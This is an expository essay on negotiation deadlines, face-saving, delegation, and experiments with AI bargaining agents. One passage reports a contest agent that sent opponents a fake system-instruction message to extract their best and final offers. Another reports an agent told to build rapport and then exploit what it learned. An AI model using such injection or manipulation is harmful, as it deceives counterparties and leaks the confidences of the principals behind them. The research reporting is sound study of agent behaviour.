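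The theory doesn't need many people to be this obstinate, because suspecting that someone is obstinate is enough, but the suspicion must have some basis. Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015), in *Bargaining and reputation*, put obstinate bargainers into a laboratory version of Abreu and Gul's game and found that other participants imitated them. Some participants instead opened with demands that already gave way to the obstinate bargainers. So people do copy stubbornness when they know it exists, but it is much less certain how often this explains late deals outside the laboratory.

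### When an offer gives away a deadline

In *Bargaining with Deadlines*, Sandholm and Vulkan (1999) modeled automated negotiation between two agents. Each agent has a firm deadline that the other doesn't know, and either can make or accept an offer at any time.

Suppose the buyer's agent must close by 3 pm and the seller's by 5 pm. At noon, the buyer's agent considers proposing $80. An agent with plenty of time would have no reason to propose that, because it could expect the other side to run out of time first and give up everything. The proposal would therefore suggest an early deadline, and the seller's agent should refuse and wait. If the seller's agent accepted instead, the buyer's agent would learn that it had offered too much and could have outwaited its opponent. So neither agent makes an offer, and at 3 pm the buyer's agent pays the full $100.

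Sandholm and Vulkan proved that when two rational agents negotiate, each with a deadline, the only equilibrium outcome is that both wait until the earlier deadline, and the agent facing it then concedes everything. In most cases, this holds however patient or risk-averse the agents are.

People do wait until the deadline, including most of the pairs at Bilkent. But the result also depends on the buyer keeping his deadline secret. When his time runs out at 3 pm, the seller loses the deal too, and she holds out only because she doesn't know about his deadline. If he had told her at noon and she had believed him, they would both have been bargaining against the same deadline, and he would have been no weaker than she was.

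The psychologist Don Moore argued in *Myopic prediction, self-destructive secrecy, and the unexpected benefits of revealing final deadlines* (2004) that human negotiators hurt themselves by hiding a final deadline. They think of the deadline as their own problem and forget that it also ends the talks for the other side.

*Effects of Revealing Final Deadlines on Negotiation Outcomes* describes an experiment by Francesca Gino and Moore that varied the time pressure, whether the other side knew about it, and how good each side's outside option was. Negotiators gained from revealing their deadlines even when their outside options were poor. This evidence calls for caution because Harvard investigators concluded that Gino had falsified data in other papers, which she denies, and Moore (2024) states that Gino conducted this study and collected and analysed its data.

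The psychological explanation is also less certain than it seemed. According to *Myopic perception of having a deadline in negotiations*, people's short-sighted view of their own deadline disappeared when they rated the influence of deadlines in general before estimating a price. When pairs then negotiated under a tight deadline, whether they had this short-sighted view made no difference to how often they reached an impasse or to their final prices.

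Moore's advice is compatible with Sandholm and Vulkan's result, because Moore's concerns deadlines that the other side knows and theirs concerns deadlines that stay hidden. The difficulty is getting the other side to believe a stated deadline. A buyer who has until five could say he has until three to hurry the seller. If she suspects him of doing this, telling her his real deadline won't help him much.

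An early offer can backfire in another way. Gneezy and colleagues mention a 1993 model by Fershtman and Seidmann in which anyone who rejects an offer can never accept a worse one later. If the seller offers $85 at noon and the buyer refuses, he can't later agree to pay $90, so both sides have reason to leave serious bargaining until the deadline. A person who would be ashamed to take less than he has already turned down is in much the same position.

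### Showing the members a fight

A union leader who accepts a 3% raise on the first morning will hear from members who think she could have had 4%. If she accepts the same 3% just before midnight on the last day, she can tell them there was nothing more to get. The members know how long she negotiated, but not what the employer would have conceded. The employer's negotiator has a board to answer to and may also want to finish late, and the two may even stage the struggle together.

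Finishing early would look bad, and that may be enough to keep every negotiator there until the deadline, even though a late finish is no evidence of effort when everyone finishes late.

Roth's objection is more serious. The students in his lottery games bargained for their own prizes, with no constituents to impress, and still tended to settle at the last moment. So the deadline effect doesn't require an audience. An audience may well add to the effect in labor talks, but we can't tell how much from the dates on which unions and employers sign contracts.

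### What each explanation requires

The explanations differ in what they require of a bargainer, so someone who lacks a sense of time or has no audience could still wait for one of the other reasons.

| Why wait? | Sense of time | Foresight | Concern for reputation | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To make the last offer an ultimatum | Precise, down to the last moment for an answer | Predicting the reply to a final offer | None | None |
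| To signal or screen | Time left and the cost of delay | Predicting later prices and who will accept them | Only about how keen one seems | None |
| To pass for someone who never yields | The growing risk that talks will end | Judging when the other side will give in | Essential | Only the other side |
| To avoid revealing a deadline | One's own deadline | Working out what an offer would reveal | Only about how much time one seems to have | None |
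| To show constituents a fight | Rough, enough to finish late | Predicting how constituents will react | Essential | Essential |

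## Face, and why people hold out to keep it

Waiting helps a negotiator only while a better offer may still come. A seller who would rather have $60 than keep her machine gains nothing by turning down $80 in the last second before a five o'clock deadline. If she turns it down anyway, she must care about something besides the money from this sale, and that may be saving face.

### What a person claims by taking a position

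In a 1955 essay, reprinted in *Interaction Ritual* (1967), the sociologist Erving Goffman defined face as the "positive social value a person effectively claims for himself" in dealing with others. People claim it by taking what Goffman calls a line, a pattern of words and acts that expresses how they see the situation and themselves. A seller who announces that she won't go below $85 takes the line of someone who knows what her machine is worth and means what she says. Others then respond to her on that basis, and she can't easily abandon the line. If she sells for $80, her behavior no longer fits that image, and she loses face.

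Face therefore depends on other people in a way that private self-respect does not. Goffman describes it as "on loan" from society. His account covers indirect contact as well as meetings in person, so someone can lose face by letter or in a chat window.

The linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson later used face to explain politeness in all societies, according to eLanguages' *Social interaction and face*. Spiers (1998), in *The use of face work and politeness theory*, summarizes face as the public self-image that a person wishes to claim. Brown and Levinson also distinguished the wish for approval from the wish to act without interference. A threat can go against both wishes, because it treats the other person as weak and tries to restrict what they do.

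Concern for face sometimes helps a deal go through. Goffman mentions street salesmen who act as if the sale were certain, so that a reluctant customer buys to spare them embarrassment. Losing face seems to matter more to people than gaining it. *On the Concept of Face* argues that nobody has to seek more face, but that people who lose face find it harder to function in society. People can also lose face through the acts of those close to them, which would matter to anyone who sends a representative to bargain.

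### Other reasons to refuse a good price

An onlooker who sees a seller turn down a profitable price can't tell why. She may want to save face, but at least three other motives could produce the same refusal. A change in the circumstances of the sale can help tell face apart from the others.

The seller may refuse a low offer because she dislikes unfair splits. If the buyer's final offer is $62, she gets $2 of the surplus and he gets $38, and some people would rather have nothing. To test whether she is saving face instead, suppose the two trade once through a website that hides their names, and nobody else ever learns the price. If she still refuses $62, she isn't protecting her image before others, although she may be protecting her own opinion of herself. Another test is to offer her $80 after she has publicly promised not to go below $85. That price splits the surplus evenly, so if she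 refuses it, she is probably not objecting to unfairness.

Refusing an offer can also protect profits on later deals. Suppose a dealer who pays $60 for each machine turns down $75 and loses a $15 profit. If word of the discount would have forced him to charge the next ten customers $75 instead of $85, he has saved $100. A dealer's last sale before he retires helps separate this motive from saving face, because he has no later customers to think of. If he refuses $75 while his friends are watching but takes it once they have left, he is protecting face. The two motives can overlap, however. Goffman thought that people fear losing face partly because others may treat them with less consideration afterwards, and that strangers who will never meet again are freer to put up with humiliation.

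A political leader may refuse to back down because she would lose support. In his 1994 paper *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, the political scientist James Fearon modelled international crises as wars of attrition in which leaders who back down suffer "audience costs". A leader can feel no embarrassment and still turn down a sensible compromise because it would lose her the next election. The way to distinguish this motive from face-saving is to see whether she would make a concession that only the opposing negotiator will ever know about. Voters couldn't punish her for it, so if she still refuses, she may be protecting her face before her opponent.

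### Humiliation and threats in the laboratory

The psychologist Bert Brown (1968) came close to separating the effect of losing face from the effect of being treated unfairly. In his bargaining experiment, someone secretly working for him systematically exploited the subjects. An audience then told some subjects that they had looked foolish and weak, and told others, who had been exploited in a similar way, that they had looked good. According to Johnson, in *Compliance, deterrent threats, and the need to save face*, the humiliated subjects were more likely to retaliate and did so more severely, even though it meant giving up some of their own gains.

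Both groups had been exploited, so unfair treatment alone can't explain why one retaliated more strongly. The audience's verdict explains the difference better, although an insult can also make people angry, and angry people may retaliate without caring how they look. Johnson doesn't give the number of subjects, so it's hard to judge how reliable Brown's result is.

Johnson's own 1971 experiment tested whether threats lose their force when a person needs to save face. Twenty male students at the State University of New York at Buffalo took part. Each sat across a barrier from an opponent who was secretly working with the experimenter, and moved step by step across a map towards one of three goals. The goals were worth 3,000, 1,000 and 300 points, and only the student could reach the 300-point goal. His points determined his pay. If both players went for the same goal, the first to arrive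 got all the points.

After the student's first step towards the best goal, his opponent, a confederate, sent him a note saying he would lose 3,000 points if he went there. A student who defied the threat could at best break even if the opponent carried it out. Meanwhile, the opponent was heading for the best goal himself and leaving the 1,000-point goal free.

An observer plotted every move on a large wall map. Ten students had a male observer and the other ten had an attractive female observer, because earlier work suggested that men in a competition care more about how they look to a woman.

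| Response to the threat | Male observer | Female observer |
|---|---|---|
| Gave up the goal at once | 9 | 2 |
| Defied the threat, then gave up | 1 | 4 |
| Never gave up | 0 | 4 |

If the observer made no difference, a gap as wide as nine against two would turn up in fewer than one experiment in a hundred. The students with the female observer also rated themselves as less friendly and their opponent as more foolish and less greedy. Johnson inferred that they had come to see the threat as a personal attack rather than a move in a game about money. The advice was to make threats in private.

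Chance is therefore a poor explanation of the result, but the experiment has other weaknesses. The results include no direct measure of how much the students worried about face, and an attractive observer could have affected young men in other ways, such as making them more competitive in general. The subjects were students at one American university more than half a century ago. Small experiments also tend to exaggerate effects, because those that happen to find large differences are more likely to be published. It is reasonable to believe that an audience can make people defy a threat, but not that it generally cuts immediate compliance from 90% to 20%.

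*Face Threat Sensitivity in Negotiations* (White, Tynan and colleagues, 2004), a later paper, points the same way. It measured how strongly people react to threats to their face. When the seller was highly sensitive, buyers and sellers were less likely to reach a deal that suited both. Sensitive job candidates bargained more competitively with recruiters, and the resulting contracts were worth less to the two sides combined.

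*Face threat sensitivity in distributive negotiations* found the opposite reaction. When people sensitive to face threats negotiated against a competitive opponent, their self-esteem fell, they demanded less and they got worse terms. A threat to face can apparently make a person give in as well as hold out, so knowing that someone cares about face isn't enough to predict an impasse.

There is clearer evidence that people will give up resources to save face. In *Saving Face and Group Identity*, most participants did so to prevent the public exposure of the worst performer in their group, whether that was themselves or another member. They were less willing to do this for individual strangers. The experiment didn't involve an insulting offer, so a dislike of unfair offers can't explain the result, though concern for reputation within the group may.

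### Bargaining under the eyes of constituents

Many negotiators have to justify the outcome to the people they represent, who may decide their pay or promotion. Psychologists call this accountability to constituents. Gelfand and Realo (1999) review two decades of research on it in *Individualism-Collectivism and Accountability in Intergroup Negotiations*. They cite several experiments, including Klimoski and Ash (1974), in which accountable representatives were more reluctant to concede or used more aggressive tactics. In one of these, by Benton (1972), accountable representatives took longer, rejected more offers and reached more unequal deals.

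Roloff and Campion found that accountable bargainers opened with more extreme offers and deadlocked more often. Giving them authority to reach an agreement reduced the deadlocks, but they still deadlocked more often than bargainers who answered to nobody.

Representatives seem to assume that their constituents want toughness. In an experiment that Gelfand and Realo describe, representatives given no instructions bargained much like those told to compete. In another, representatives thought their constituents cared more about winning than the representatives themselves did. A third found that accountable representatives tended to divide resources in ways they thought would please their constituents, rather than in ways that would help them most.

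Face is only one possible reason people hold out. When constituents control a representative's reward, looking tough may simply be the best way to earn it.

The average effect is also modest. *Determinants of Compromising Behavior in Negotiation* (Druckman, 1993) combined the results of more than 70 bargaining experiments and expressed each effect as a correlation, from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect one). The average correlation with unwillingness to yield was 0.24 for representing a group and 0.28 for bargaining in front of others. Squared, these correlations account for roughly 6% and 8% of the variation. Time pressure and the distance between opening positions both had stronger effects.

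Audiences had a larger effect when people risked losing face. The largest effect, 0.39, came from a 1970 experiment by Bert Brown in which people had to describe embarrassing feelings in front of others. The smallest, 0.18, came from an experiment where people defended a position they didn't hold, so they had less to be embarrassed about.

Ben-Yoav and Pruitt (1984) even found that representatives yielded more than people who bargained for themselves, with a correlation of −0.46. Druckman attributes this to the representatives approaching the task cooperatively and giving ground to get a settlement. Without this experiment, the average correlation for representing a group rises from 0.24 to 0.30.

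Gelfand and Realo's more general explanation is that accountability makes people do what they believe their group approves of. They had 102 American students, 66 of them white and 36 Asian American, negotiate in pairs over an advertisement. In some pairs, each student had to write a page justifying the deal to a "manager", who then decided how many lottery tickets the student would get. Among these pairs, those who valued their ties to others more were readier to concede, cooperated more and earned more. Among the other pairs, the pattern was reversed.

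That experiment had only 51 pairs, so the result needs support from other studies. Gelfand and Realo found a similar pattern when 109 students in the United States and Estonia read about a negotiation and said how cooperative they expected it to be. But what people expect from a written scenario is weaker evidence than how they bargain.

The make-up of each side matters too. *Negotiating as a Group Representative* reports that hawkish constituents influence representatives more than dovish ones do. *Groups and solos in context* (O'Connor, 1997) found that accountability made solo negotiators competitive, whereas team members shared the pressure and each felt little responsibility for the outcome.

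### What it costs to break one's word

Suppose the seller of the machine has publicly said "not below $85" and the buyer has said "not above $75". Their reservation values are still $60 and $100, but at any price, at least one of them must now break a public promise.

Let *f* be the loss of face from breaking one's word, measured in dollars. If the seller accepts a price *p* below $85, her gain is *p* − 60 − *f*, so she needs at least 60 + *f*. If the buyer pays more than $75, his gain is 100 − *p* − *f*, so he will pay at most 100 − *f*.

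If breaking one's word feels like losing $30, the seller would need $90 to make breaking hers worthwhile. She could accept $85 without breaking it, so she never goes below that. By the same reasoning, the buyer never goes above $75. No price suits both, so they lose the whole $40.

If losing face feels to each side like losing only $10, the seller will accept $70 or more and the buyer will pay up to $90, so they can agree on any price in that range. At $80, each gains $20 in money and loses $10 in face. A deal is possible only if the loss of face feels like $20 or less to each. At $20, the only possible price is $80, which leaves both no better off than having no deal.

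The two losses needn't be equal:

| Seller's loss of face | Buyer's loss of face | Prices both would accept |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | $10 | $70 to $90 |
| $20 | $20 | $80 only |
| $30 | $30 | None |
| $30 | $10 | $85 to $90 |

In the last row, the seller's pride helps her. She won't go below $85, and the buyer would rather suffer a little embarrassment than lose the machine. Her public promise is a commitment, a step that makes it harder for her to back down later. This gives bargainers a reason to make such promises on purpose, but if both do and both would find retreat painful enough, they reach an impasse.

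Political scientists make similar calculations about leaders. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (2018) treats the penalty for backing down as a single quantity in a leader's payoff. The machine example makes the simplifying assumption that every broken promise hurts equally. A seller who has said $85 would probably find $84 less embarrassing than $70, which should make small retreats easier than they appear in the table.

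### Deadlines that excuse a concession and deadlines that harden people

The loss of face from conceding can shrink as a deadline approaches. Suppose breaking one's word feels like losing $30 at noon, when conceding would look weak, but only $10 at 4:58 pm, two minutes before the deadline, when either side can say there was no time left to get more. At noon no price is acceptable to both sides, but at 4:58 any price from $70 to $90 is. The deadline gives both sides an excuse to concede, as a midnight deadline does for a union leader. A proposal from a third party can provide a similar excuse.

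In Fearon's model, by contrast, audience costs, the penalties for backing down in public, grow as a confrontation continues. If the seller and buyer repeat their demands all day before a growing crowd, the loss from backing down could rise from $10 in the morning to $30 by late afternoon. By then they are too committed to accept a deal they could have made at nine.

Mosterd and Rutte (2000), in *Effects of Time Pressure and Accountability to Constituents on Negotiation*, ran an experiment with the payoffs of a game of chicken, in which each player does best by standing firm while the other yields, and both do worst if neither yields. Time pressure made people who negotiated for themselves less competitive, and they reached more agreements. It made people who negotiated for constituents more competitive, and they reached more impasses.

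One possible reason representatives hold out under a deadline is that they can use it to excuse failure as well as concession. A representative who returns without a deal can blame the lack of time, while one who gave way still has to defend the terms. But time pressure also caused impasses among the students at Bilkent, who had no constituents to answer to.

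## What changes when a representative bargains

Representatives who answer to constituents often hold out because those constituents will judge them. A representative may also hold out because she has no authority to concede, and this can help the person who sent her.

### An agent who can't say yes

Schelling (1956) argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* that a bargainer can gain strength by losing the ability to back down. A principal can lose that ability by hiring an agent, giving the agent fixed instructions, and then making himself unreachable.

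Suppose the buyer of the machine sends an agent with orders to pay no more than $70, then boards a flight that lands after five. At 4:58 the seller knows that the agent can't pay more and that nobody can change the orders in time. She can take $70 and gain $10, or lose the sale. If the buyer had come himself, she could have held out for $90, because he would rather pay that than go home without the machine. Schelling gives the similar example of a messenger who carries an offer so far from his principal that the two can't communicate again before time runs out.

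A principal can also hand the bargaining to someone with stronger reasons to stand firm. Schelling noted that an insurance company is more likely than a motorist to carry out a threat to sue over a dented car, because the company has a reputation to keep up for later accidents.

Both ideas seem to suit AI agents. Software can block any payment above $70, and a company whose agents bargain with thousands of suppliers has the same reason as the insurer not to give way.

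### Orders that the other side can't see

The buyer's limit helps him only if the seller knows about it and believes it. Suppose his agent says at 4:58 that it can't go above $70, and she considers asking for $80. She would lose a $10 gain if the limit is real, but gain $20 if it's a bluff. She should settle for $70 only if she thinks the limit is at least 50% likely to be real. Any buyer can tell his agent to claim a limit, so the claim alone shouldn't persuade her.

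Economists study this problem as strategic delegation, which means choosing an agent's instructions or pay to change how others respond. Much of the theory assumes everyone can see the agents' contracts. Fershtman, Judd and Kalai showed in 1991 that such observable contracts can help two principals cooperate.

Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, considered what happens when the contracts are hidden. Suppose the buyer secretly forbids his agent to pay more than $70. The seller, unaware of this, asks for $80, as she would have done anyway. The agent refuses, and the buyer loses a $20 gain. The buyer has no reason to give a secret order, because it can't lower the price she asks. Katz concluded that hidden contracts do not commit anyone if everyone knows that the principal can write a contract that solves the ordinary problems of managing an agent, and that principal and agent have the same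 preferences over income and effort.

As Katz also pointed out, these conditions typically fail. When they do, a term that a principal included for ordinary management reasons can also commit the agent. For example, weaker language models sometimes accept deals that lose money, so a careful firm will put a hard spending cap in its software whether or not it wants to look tough. A seller who knows this can believe there is a cap without seeing it, though she still has to guess how high it is.

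Hidden orders may also work when one side moves after the other. If the seller already expects the buyer's agent to refuse anything above $70, she asks for $70. Nobody then tests the order, so the buyer loses nothing by giving it. *Unobservable contracts as precommitments* proves that when both sides can sign hidden contracts, expectations like hers can support a very wide range of outcomes. The machine could sell for almost any price between $60 and $100. A hidden order is therefore useful to a buyer whose opponent already expects it, but the proof doesn't show him how to create that expectation.

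### A prompt that its owner can rewrite

An AI agent's instructions are normally private. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes system prompts, the standing instructions added to whatever a user types, as generally hidden. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that bargain for private users, notes that American agency law also expects an agent to keep its principal's confidences. So an agent that behaves properly won't show its instructions to the other side unless its principal agrees.

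Some agents still leak their prompts. One entry in the negotiation contest run by Vaccaro and colleagues sent opponents a message that looked like a system instruction. It asked them to list three offers, from opening to best and final, and promised that the sender wouldn't see the answers. The trick worked well enough to make this agent one of the best at claiming value. A leak like this weakens a principal by revealing what he would accept, but it doesn't guarantee to the other side that he won't change his mind.

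Even a prompt that both sides can read is a weak commitment, because its owner can rewrite it in seconds. The buyer's flight matters as much as his orders because it keeps him from changing them. Dutta's *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* builds a modern version of Schelling's argument in which the power to commit comes from the cost of conceding. Changing "$70" to "$90" in a text box carries no such cost.

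A private, editable prompt therefore doesn't commit anyone by itself. It could if combined with something the other side can check, such as a marketplace that locks each agent's limit until the deadline and confirms the lock to both parties. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) studies a much more demanding arrangement. It extends the theory of program equilibrium, in which each side bargains through a program that can depend on the other side's program. Under certain conditions, agents that can make such commitments can cooperate fully without a mediator.

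An agent that has to ask its principal before conceding can lose a deal at the last minute, but the requirement can also serve as a commitment. If the buyer knows that the seller's agent needs her approval to go below $80, and that she is in a meeting until after five, he may agree to pay $80.

### How much patience to prescribe

A principal who can't commit to a price may try to gain by making the agent patient. Rubinstein's theory of alternating offers shows how much there is to gain. Each round of delay multiplies a side's gain by its discount factor δ. If δ₁ belongs to the side that makes the first offer and δ₂ to the other side, the first proposer's share of the surplus is

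(1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂).

To see why, let *x* be the first proposer's share and *y* the share the other side would keep if it made the offer. The first proposer offers just enough that the other side gains nothing by waiting, so 1 − *x* = δ₂*y*. When the roles are reversed, 1 − *y* = δ₁*x*. Combining these equations gives the formula.

Suppose the seller's agent makes the first offer for the machine. If both agents have a δ of 0.9, the seller gets 0.1/0.19, or 53% of the surplus, and the price is about $81. If her instructions raise her agent's δ to 0.99 while the δ of the buyer's agent stays at 0.9, she gets 0.1/0.109, or 92%, and the price is about $97. If both agents have a δ of 0.99, she gets 0.01/0.0199, or 50%, and the price is about $80.

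| Seller's share of the surplus | Buyer's agent at 0.9 | Buyer's agent at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller's agent at 0.9 | 53% | 9% |
| Seller's agent at 0.99 | 92% | 50% |

The buyer and seller each do better by choosing 0.99, whatever the other chooses. Both therefore have an incentive to tell their representatives to be patient, but if both do, the outcome is almost the same as before.

Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Position*, treat the design of agents as a game between the people who deploy them, and show that it can end badly for everyone. In Rubinstein's model, competing to deploy the more patient agent does no such harm. The first offer always matches what the other side could get by waiting, so the other side accepts it at once and neither agent has to wait.

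But the first proposer can make such an offer only if it knows the other agent's δ. Suppose the seller's agent thinks the buyer's agent is at 0.9 when it is at 0.99. It offers the buyer 8% of the surplus, about $3. The buyer's agent expects to get about half by waiting, so it refuses. The refusal doesn't prove that it is patient, because an impatient agent might refuse in order to seem patient, and more rounds can go by while the seller's agent works out which kind it faces. In this theory, then, delay arises when the settings are private or one side misjudges them. The principals bear the real losses from waiting. If the seller loses a tenth of her gain with each round, the 0.99 in her prompt doesn't reduce that loss.

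Keeping an agent's discount factor of 0.99 secret has the same weakness as keeping its price limit secret, since the other side won't offer more to an agent it doesn't know is patient.

### Nine models with their patience announced

Liang and Xu tested bargaining in which each agent knows how patient the other is. They ran 9,840 negotiations using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A seller makes a product for $30 a unit, and a buyer resells it for $60 a unit. Only the buyer knows whether customers will want about 80 units or about 40. The two agents bargain over a quantity and a total payment. In the main experiments, both agents' prompts state both discount factors.

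In the core set of 2,160 negotiations, each model bargained with a copy of itself. The agents reached a deal 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the possible surplus before any deduction for delay. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical benchmark, where every deal comes in the first round except when the seller opens and demand is low, when it takes two rounds. After the deduction for delay, the agents kept about 66% of the possible surplus.

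The agents were slow even though they knew each other's patience. Liang and Xu trace the delay to sellers' opening offers, which averaged 60.5 units, close to the midpoint between high and low demand. A rational seller would open with a contract that only a high-demand buyer would accept, and learn at once which kind of buyer she faced. The most capable models were the slowest, taking 3.25 rounds compared with 2.75 for the weakest tier.

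Patience raised a party's share of the surplus, but by less than the theory predicts. Buyers got 71% on average when their δ was 0.9 and the seller's was 0.4, and 40% when these values were reversed. The theoretical benchmarks are 91% and 13%.

Liang and Xu call the patience set in a model's prompt the strongest single driver of the division. It accounts for 90% of the variation explained by the four factors they compared, which also included the level of demand, who opened, and how capable the model was. But all four together explained only 15% of the variation in buyers' shares, so patience accounts for about 14% of the total. Much of the rest is chance or depends on who made the model. When models bargained with copies of themselves, buyers got an average of 40% with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's.

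To find the best δ for the agent, a separate analysis compared 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9 while holding the other side's δ at 0.9. It calculated what the principal would earn at each value, given the real cost of delay. The table shows the number of models for which each value gave the principal the highest average earnings.

| Principal and real δ | Tell the agent the truth | Overstate patience | Understate patience |
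|---|---|---|---|
| Seller, 0.9 | 9 | Not tested | 0 |
| Seller, 0.7 | 2 | 7 | 0 |
| Buyer, 0.9 | 4 | Not tested | 5 |
| Buyer, 0.7 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The sellers' results fit the theory. Sellers who lost a lot from delay usually gained by having their agents bargain as if delay mattered little. Sellers with a real δ of 0.9 did best with the most patient setting available, and nobody knows whether 0.99 would have been even better.

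The buyers' results don't fit this pattern. With a real δ of 0.9, five of the nine models earned more for the buyer when the prompt understated his patience. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini gained the most, when the prompt set δ to 0.7. Faster deals explain little of this, because buyers' agents at 0.7 finished only about a third of a round sooner. Poor arithmetic may partly explain GPT-4o-mini's gain, since as a buyer it accepted a loss-making contract in about a third of its negotiations. A firm would have to test its own model in its own role before choosing which δ to put in the prompt.

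Liang and Xu's experiment leaves out the two things that matter most for commitment. The two principals never choose their settings against each other, and neither side's patience is hidden from the other. The experimenter truthfully announced each agent's discount factor (δ), whereas a real buyer would have to rely on what the other agent said. According to Liang and Xu, commercial systems such as Pactum's don't give their agents a discount factor. When Liang and Xu removed it from their prompts, the agents were just as efficient but took longer, averaging 4.02 rounds instead of 3.39.

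### A week of trading at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a trial market in which AI agents traded for 69 employees. Claude, the company's language model, first interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Each person had $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings and haggled on the office messaging system, and no human approved any deal. In the run that counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees later swapped the goods in person.

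Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market for comparison. In two of the four versions, a coin toss decided whether a person's agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model, or on Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. People with Opus completed about two more deals. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, and Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

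The people with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. They rated their deals as fair as the others rated theirs. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku got them.

Liang and Xu's results suggest that a stronger model helps mainly against weaker ones from the same company. As a buyer, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 took 52% of the surplus when bargaining with the smaller GPT-5-mini, which got 35% when it was the buyer. GPT-5.2 also earned more as a seller, partly by holding out almost half a round longer. But against flagship models from other companies, Alibaba's flagship kept only 27% of the surplus as a seller.

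Some of Anthropic's employees asked for friendly agents, and others told theirs to negotiate hard and start low. The aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on whether items sold or on what buyers paid. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. The $6 difference was no longer significant after Anthropic controlled for asking price.

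### A used car and 180,000 negotiations

Instructions mattered far more in an experiment by Imas, Lee and Misra, who asked people to write a "strategic playbook" for an AI agent that would haggle over a used Toyota. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000, and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so there was $4,000 to divide. Everyone wrote one prompt for the buyer and one for the seller, could test them as often as they liked, and earned a bonus that rose with their agents' share. An even split in both roles paid $2. Other participants bargained over the same car directly with each other online.

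*Agentic Interactions* (2026), the resulting paper, reports that the agents' outcomes were, if anything, more varied than those of the human pairs, even though the agents shared a model. In notes on a talk by Imas, Bronevetsky (2026) adds that people most often split the difference. Personal characteristics such as personality, gender and negotiating experience explained about 17% of the variation in the agents' results, although the agents knew nothing about their principals. A numerical summary of the prompts' wording explained 63%. Such summaries can fit some variation by chance, so the true figure may be lower, but the gap between the two numbers is large. Imas and colleagues call the skill of getting an agent to pursue one's goals "machine fluency".

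Human habits can affect a negotiation that no human attends, through the instructions people give their agents. An AI agent may have no face to lose, but a proud seller can write "never go below $85" into its prompt, and the agent may then turn down $80 at the deadline.

Vaccaro and colleagues measured the style of instructions on a much larger scale. The fuller version of their study covers 180,098 negotiations between agents that 278 people designed. Another language model scored each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and for dominance (firmness and assertiveness). Warm agents did better overall because they reached more deals, but in negotiations over several issues they earned fewer points per deal than colder agents. Dominant agents got more out of the deals they made, but they talked longer, and long conversations tended to end in impasse.

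MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes two negotiating agents. One, named "The Art of the Deal", was prompted to use ruthless tactics because only winning mattered. Other agents often walked away from it, so it also had trouble claiming value. The other, "Therapist 2.0", was told to build rapport above all, and then to use whatever it learned to get "every drop of value" out of the deal. It did well at both. These results are correlations, and people who write warm prompts may also write better prompts in other ways.

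### Why instructions mattered in some experiments and not in others

The experiments tested different kinds of instruction. Anthropic asked whether an aggressive tone helped, after controlling for asking prices. But an asking price is also an instruction, and probably more useful to an agent than an order to be tough. The 63% that Imas and colleagues report covers everything in the prompts, which could include tone, the opening price and when to walk away. In Liang and Xu's experiment, the instruction was a number in the formula the agent was supposed to maximize.

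The agents' alternatives also differed. A buyer's agent facing a stubborn seller of the Toyota could only concede or fall back on the dealer's price. The market at Anthropic had more than 500 listed items, so an agent could often buy elsewhere if one seller's manner was off-putting. Such competition leaves less room for style to affect the price.

Every agent in the competition ran on the same model, so little besides the prompts could explain the differences in results. In Anthropic's Project Deal, the goods, the owners and the models all differed. Imas and colleagues found that switching to better models made little difference. This may not contradict Project Deal, because a better model gives no advantage if both sides have it.

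Sample size probably explains part of the disagreement too. Project Deal had 69 people and a median price of $12, so Anthropic could easily have missed an effect of about a dollar per item. Vaccaro and colleagues studied 180,000 negotiations, enough to detect effects too small for most principals to care about. Project Deal is therefore weak evidence that tone never matters, but better evidence that it mattered less there than the choice of model.

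All these principals also had to leave their agents alone once the talks began. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) points out that the experiments by Imas and by Vaccaro and their colleagues leave out how much control a user has over an agent. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) examines what changes when the user stays involved.

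## Whether AI agents notice that time is running out

A seller who tells her agent to finish by five and leaves it alone is relying on it to keep track of the time. People who settle at the last moment know how little time is left, but language models often fail to track this, so an agent can still be haggling when the deadline passes.

In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Temporal Awareness Failures in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) call the missing ability temporal awareness. It means keeping track of how much time has passed and how much is left, expecting others to behave differently as time runs down, and adjusting one's own strategy accordingly. An agent without it might turn down $80 for the machine at 4:58. The buyer can't tell from the refusal whether the agent has lost track of the time or knows the time but doesn't connect it with the risk of losing the sale.

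### Text without a clock

*Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) gives an example of why language models lose track of time. Writing 200 tokens (word fragments) of code can take a model 4 seconds on a fast chip and 20 on a home computer, and nothing in the model's input shows which. When Garikaparthi asked GPT-4o how long its finished answers had taken, it estimated 42 seconds for tasks that had taken 8.

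Models can use the amount of text as a rough measure of time. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, showed six open models pairs of chatbot answers and asked which had taken longer to write. The models were right in 67% to 92% of cases, mostly because they judged by length. In a game about finding a bomb, some of them also reasoned more briefly as a displayed countdown ran down.

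The length of a conversation doesn't show how long an agent has waited for a reply, though. A model does no computing between messages, so a two-hour silence from the buyer looks the same to the seller's agent as a ten-second one. If the buyer stops replying at 4:30, the agent can't make a last-minute offer unless its software runs it again.

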